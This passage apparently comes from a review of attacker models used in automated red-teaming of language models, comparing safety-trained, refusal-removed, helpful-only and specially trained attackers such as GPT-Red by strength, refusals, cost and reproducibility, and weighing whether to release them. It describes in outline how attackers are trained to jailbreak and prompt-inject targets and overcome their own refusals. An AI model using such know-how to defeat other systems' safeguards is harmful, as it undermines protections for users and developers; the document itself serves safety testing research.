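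GPT-4o was a reasonable choice for most of those tasks, which included a profane rant about inflation and a story about a stabbing. A tester would have more reason to worry about GPT-4o refusing the methamphetamine task. GPT-4o also failed on all ten tasks against two smaller models trained with a rival method, STAR-1. Even if the attacker never refused, the true success rate could be as high as 31% given zero successes in ten.

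Another option is to train a safety-trained model further. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes how NVIDIA researchers deliberately started with a safety-trained model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it for successful attacks. The model improved even on types of goal not included in its training. This is good evidence that training improves an attacker's skill. It is weak evidence that training overcomes refusals, because Qwen-3 was the only model family that cooperated fully with Rahman and colleagues.

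### Helpful-only models

Wallace and colleagues describe two experiments in which OpenAI used an internal helpful-only model to try to make a target ignore its developer's instructions. In the first, the attacker did better when it could refine its attack after each reply than when it made the same number of independent attempts. In the second, the researchers trained the attacker and the target against each other. This made targets more robust than training them against a fixed attacker did, so even a willing OpenAI model benefited from training for the task.

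OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. The resulting attacker had some success against every model it trained against, despite any refusals GPT-5.5 began with.

Anthropic has used helpful-only models mainly for tasks other than attacking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's filters for blocking jailbreaks and an automated attack for testing them. Helpful-only models judged whether the target had refused and whether its answer was harmful. They also answered the original harmful question, so researchers could check whether a supposed jailbreak had obtained similar information. The paper describes the attacker only as a prompted language model. A helpful-only judge is useful whichever attacker a tester chooses, because a safety-trained judge may refuse to grade harmful replies.

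Outside testers can sometimes get early or less protected models. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, red-teamers may receive an early version without safety mitigations, which helps them assess new capabilities but can't show whether the planned mitigations work. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for access to the company's next frontier models and named the British and American government AI institutes as testing partners. These arrangements mainly provide a model to test, so a researcher who wants to use a model to attack other companies' systems needs a different kind of permission.

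A developer can avoid most of the trade-off between strength and willingness by using a helpful-only model. That model may still refuse sometimes, as Anthropic's helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 did, and it may lack the skill of a trained attacker. Outside researchers without access to such a model still face the trade-off, and they have a harder time checking the developer's results.

OpenAI's announcement of its attacker, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues report that, on deliberately hard indirect attacks and settings held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts. An outside tester can't run GPT-Red to find out which result better predicts how well GPT-5.6 will resist the next attack.

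GPT-Red may also not suit the jailbreak tests discussed here. Wallace and colleagues trained it less on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek prohibited content, and SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, reports that it is weak at multi-turn attacks.

### Comparing the options

| Attacker | Strength | Refusals | Reproducibility | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna or Mixtral | Low against current targets | Some | High, because the weights are fixed | Low | Open |
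| Recent open-weight model with refusals removed | Potentially close to the best closed models | Few to many, depending on the edit | High if the edited weights are public | Moderate to high | Open |
| Commercial safety-trained model | Highest that most outsiders can get | Often many, depending on version and instructions | Low over time | Fee for each call | Anyone the provider allows |
| Developer's helpful-only model | High | Usually few | Very low for outsiders | Low for its developer | Mainly the developer |
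| Attacker trained for the task | Very high against familiar targets | Few | High if released | High | Depends on who trained it |

The main weakness of commercial models is that results are hard to reproduce. A provider can change or withdraw a model at any time, and the two versions of Sonnet 3.5 had the same name but behaved very differently. Listing the exact dated version, as In and colleagues do for GPT-4o, helps for as long as OpenAI offers that version.

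Private attackers cause the same problem immediately. Kritz and colleagues wanted to compare their results with those of GOAT, another multi-turn attack, but could not report full HarmBench figures because they had no access to GOAT's attacker model.

Running an open-weight attacker can be expensive. Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model in about ten hours on one data-centre GPU, then needed four larger GPUs to run it. The pilot's 15 conversations took 65 minutes. At that speed, the 6,000 conversations planned would have taken about 18 days, and they would have required about 134,000 calls to the judges. Owiredu-Ashley, who had no institutional funding, dropped the larger experiment because of the cost.

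A cheaper attacker reduces only part of the cost of testing. In Kour and colleagues' standard five-turn attack, the attacker, target and judge each receive five calls. If all three models cost the same per call, a free attacker would save a third of the total. If the attacker often refuses, the tester also pays for the refusals. At a completion rate of 17%, the tester needs about six goals to get one usable attack, though the target and judge cost nothing on goals the attacker refuses outright.

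### Should researchers release their attackers?

Rahman and colleagues favour testing facilities with restricted access over widely shared attack tools, yet they publish the attack code, the library of tactics and the target's safety instructions. They redact the harmful details from the conversations. The library may be more useful to a malicious user than another uncensored model, because it made even a small attacker model effective.

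OpenAI is stricter with GPT-Red, which it keeps separate from deployed models so that adversaries can't get the attack skills trained into it. Kour and colleagues withheld their attack code for a similar reason, since their methods are simple and use models anyone can get. But they published enough detail to reproduce the experiments, so withholding the code probably delays a capable attacker only a little.

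Releasing an attacker lets other researchers check and extend the results. Zhao and Dong released their imitation of a helpful-only model. Owiredu-Ashley announces the release of the fine-tuned attacker, evaluation code and conversation logs, but withholds the attack prompts and two of the five goals. Anyone who has the attacker can generate new prompts, so withholding the old ones prevents little more than direct copying.

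The risk from releasing a model depends on what it adds to the tools already available. Thousands of uncensored models are public, so one more of ordinary ability adds little risk. A trained attacker could add more. Training made SEMA-Auto's 7-billion-parameter model effective even against hardened targets, and a malicious user could run a model of that size cheaply.

Much of the checking doesn't require the attacker's weights. For example, the round counts in ADVERSA's results table were enough to correct the attacker's reported refusal rate against Gemini. Researchers could publish such counts, along with redacted logs and the exact model version, at little risk. But those records can't show how the attacker would do against a new target. Someone outside the developer would have to run the attacker to find out, and a controlled facility could allow this without handing over the weights.
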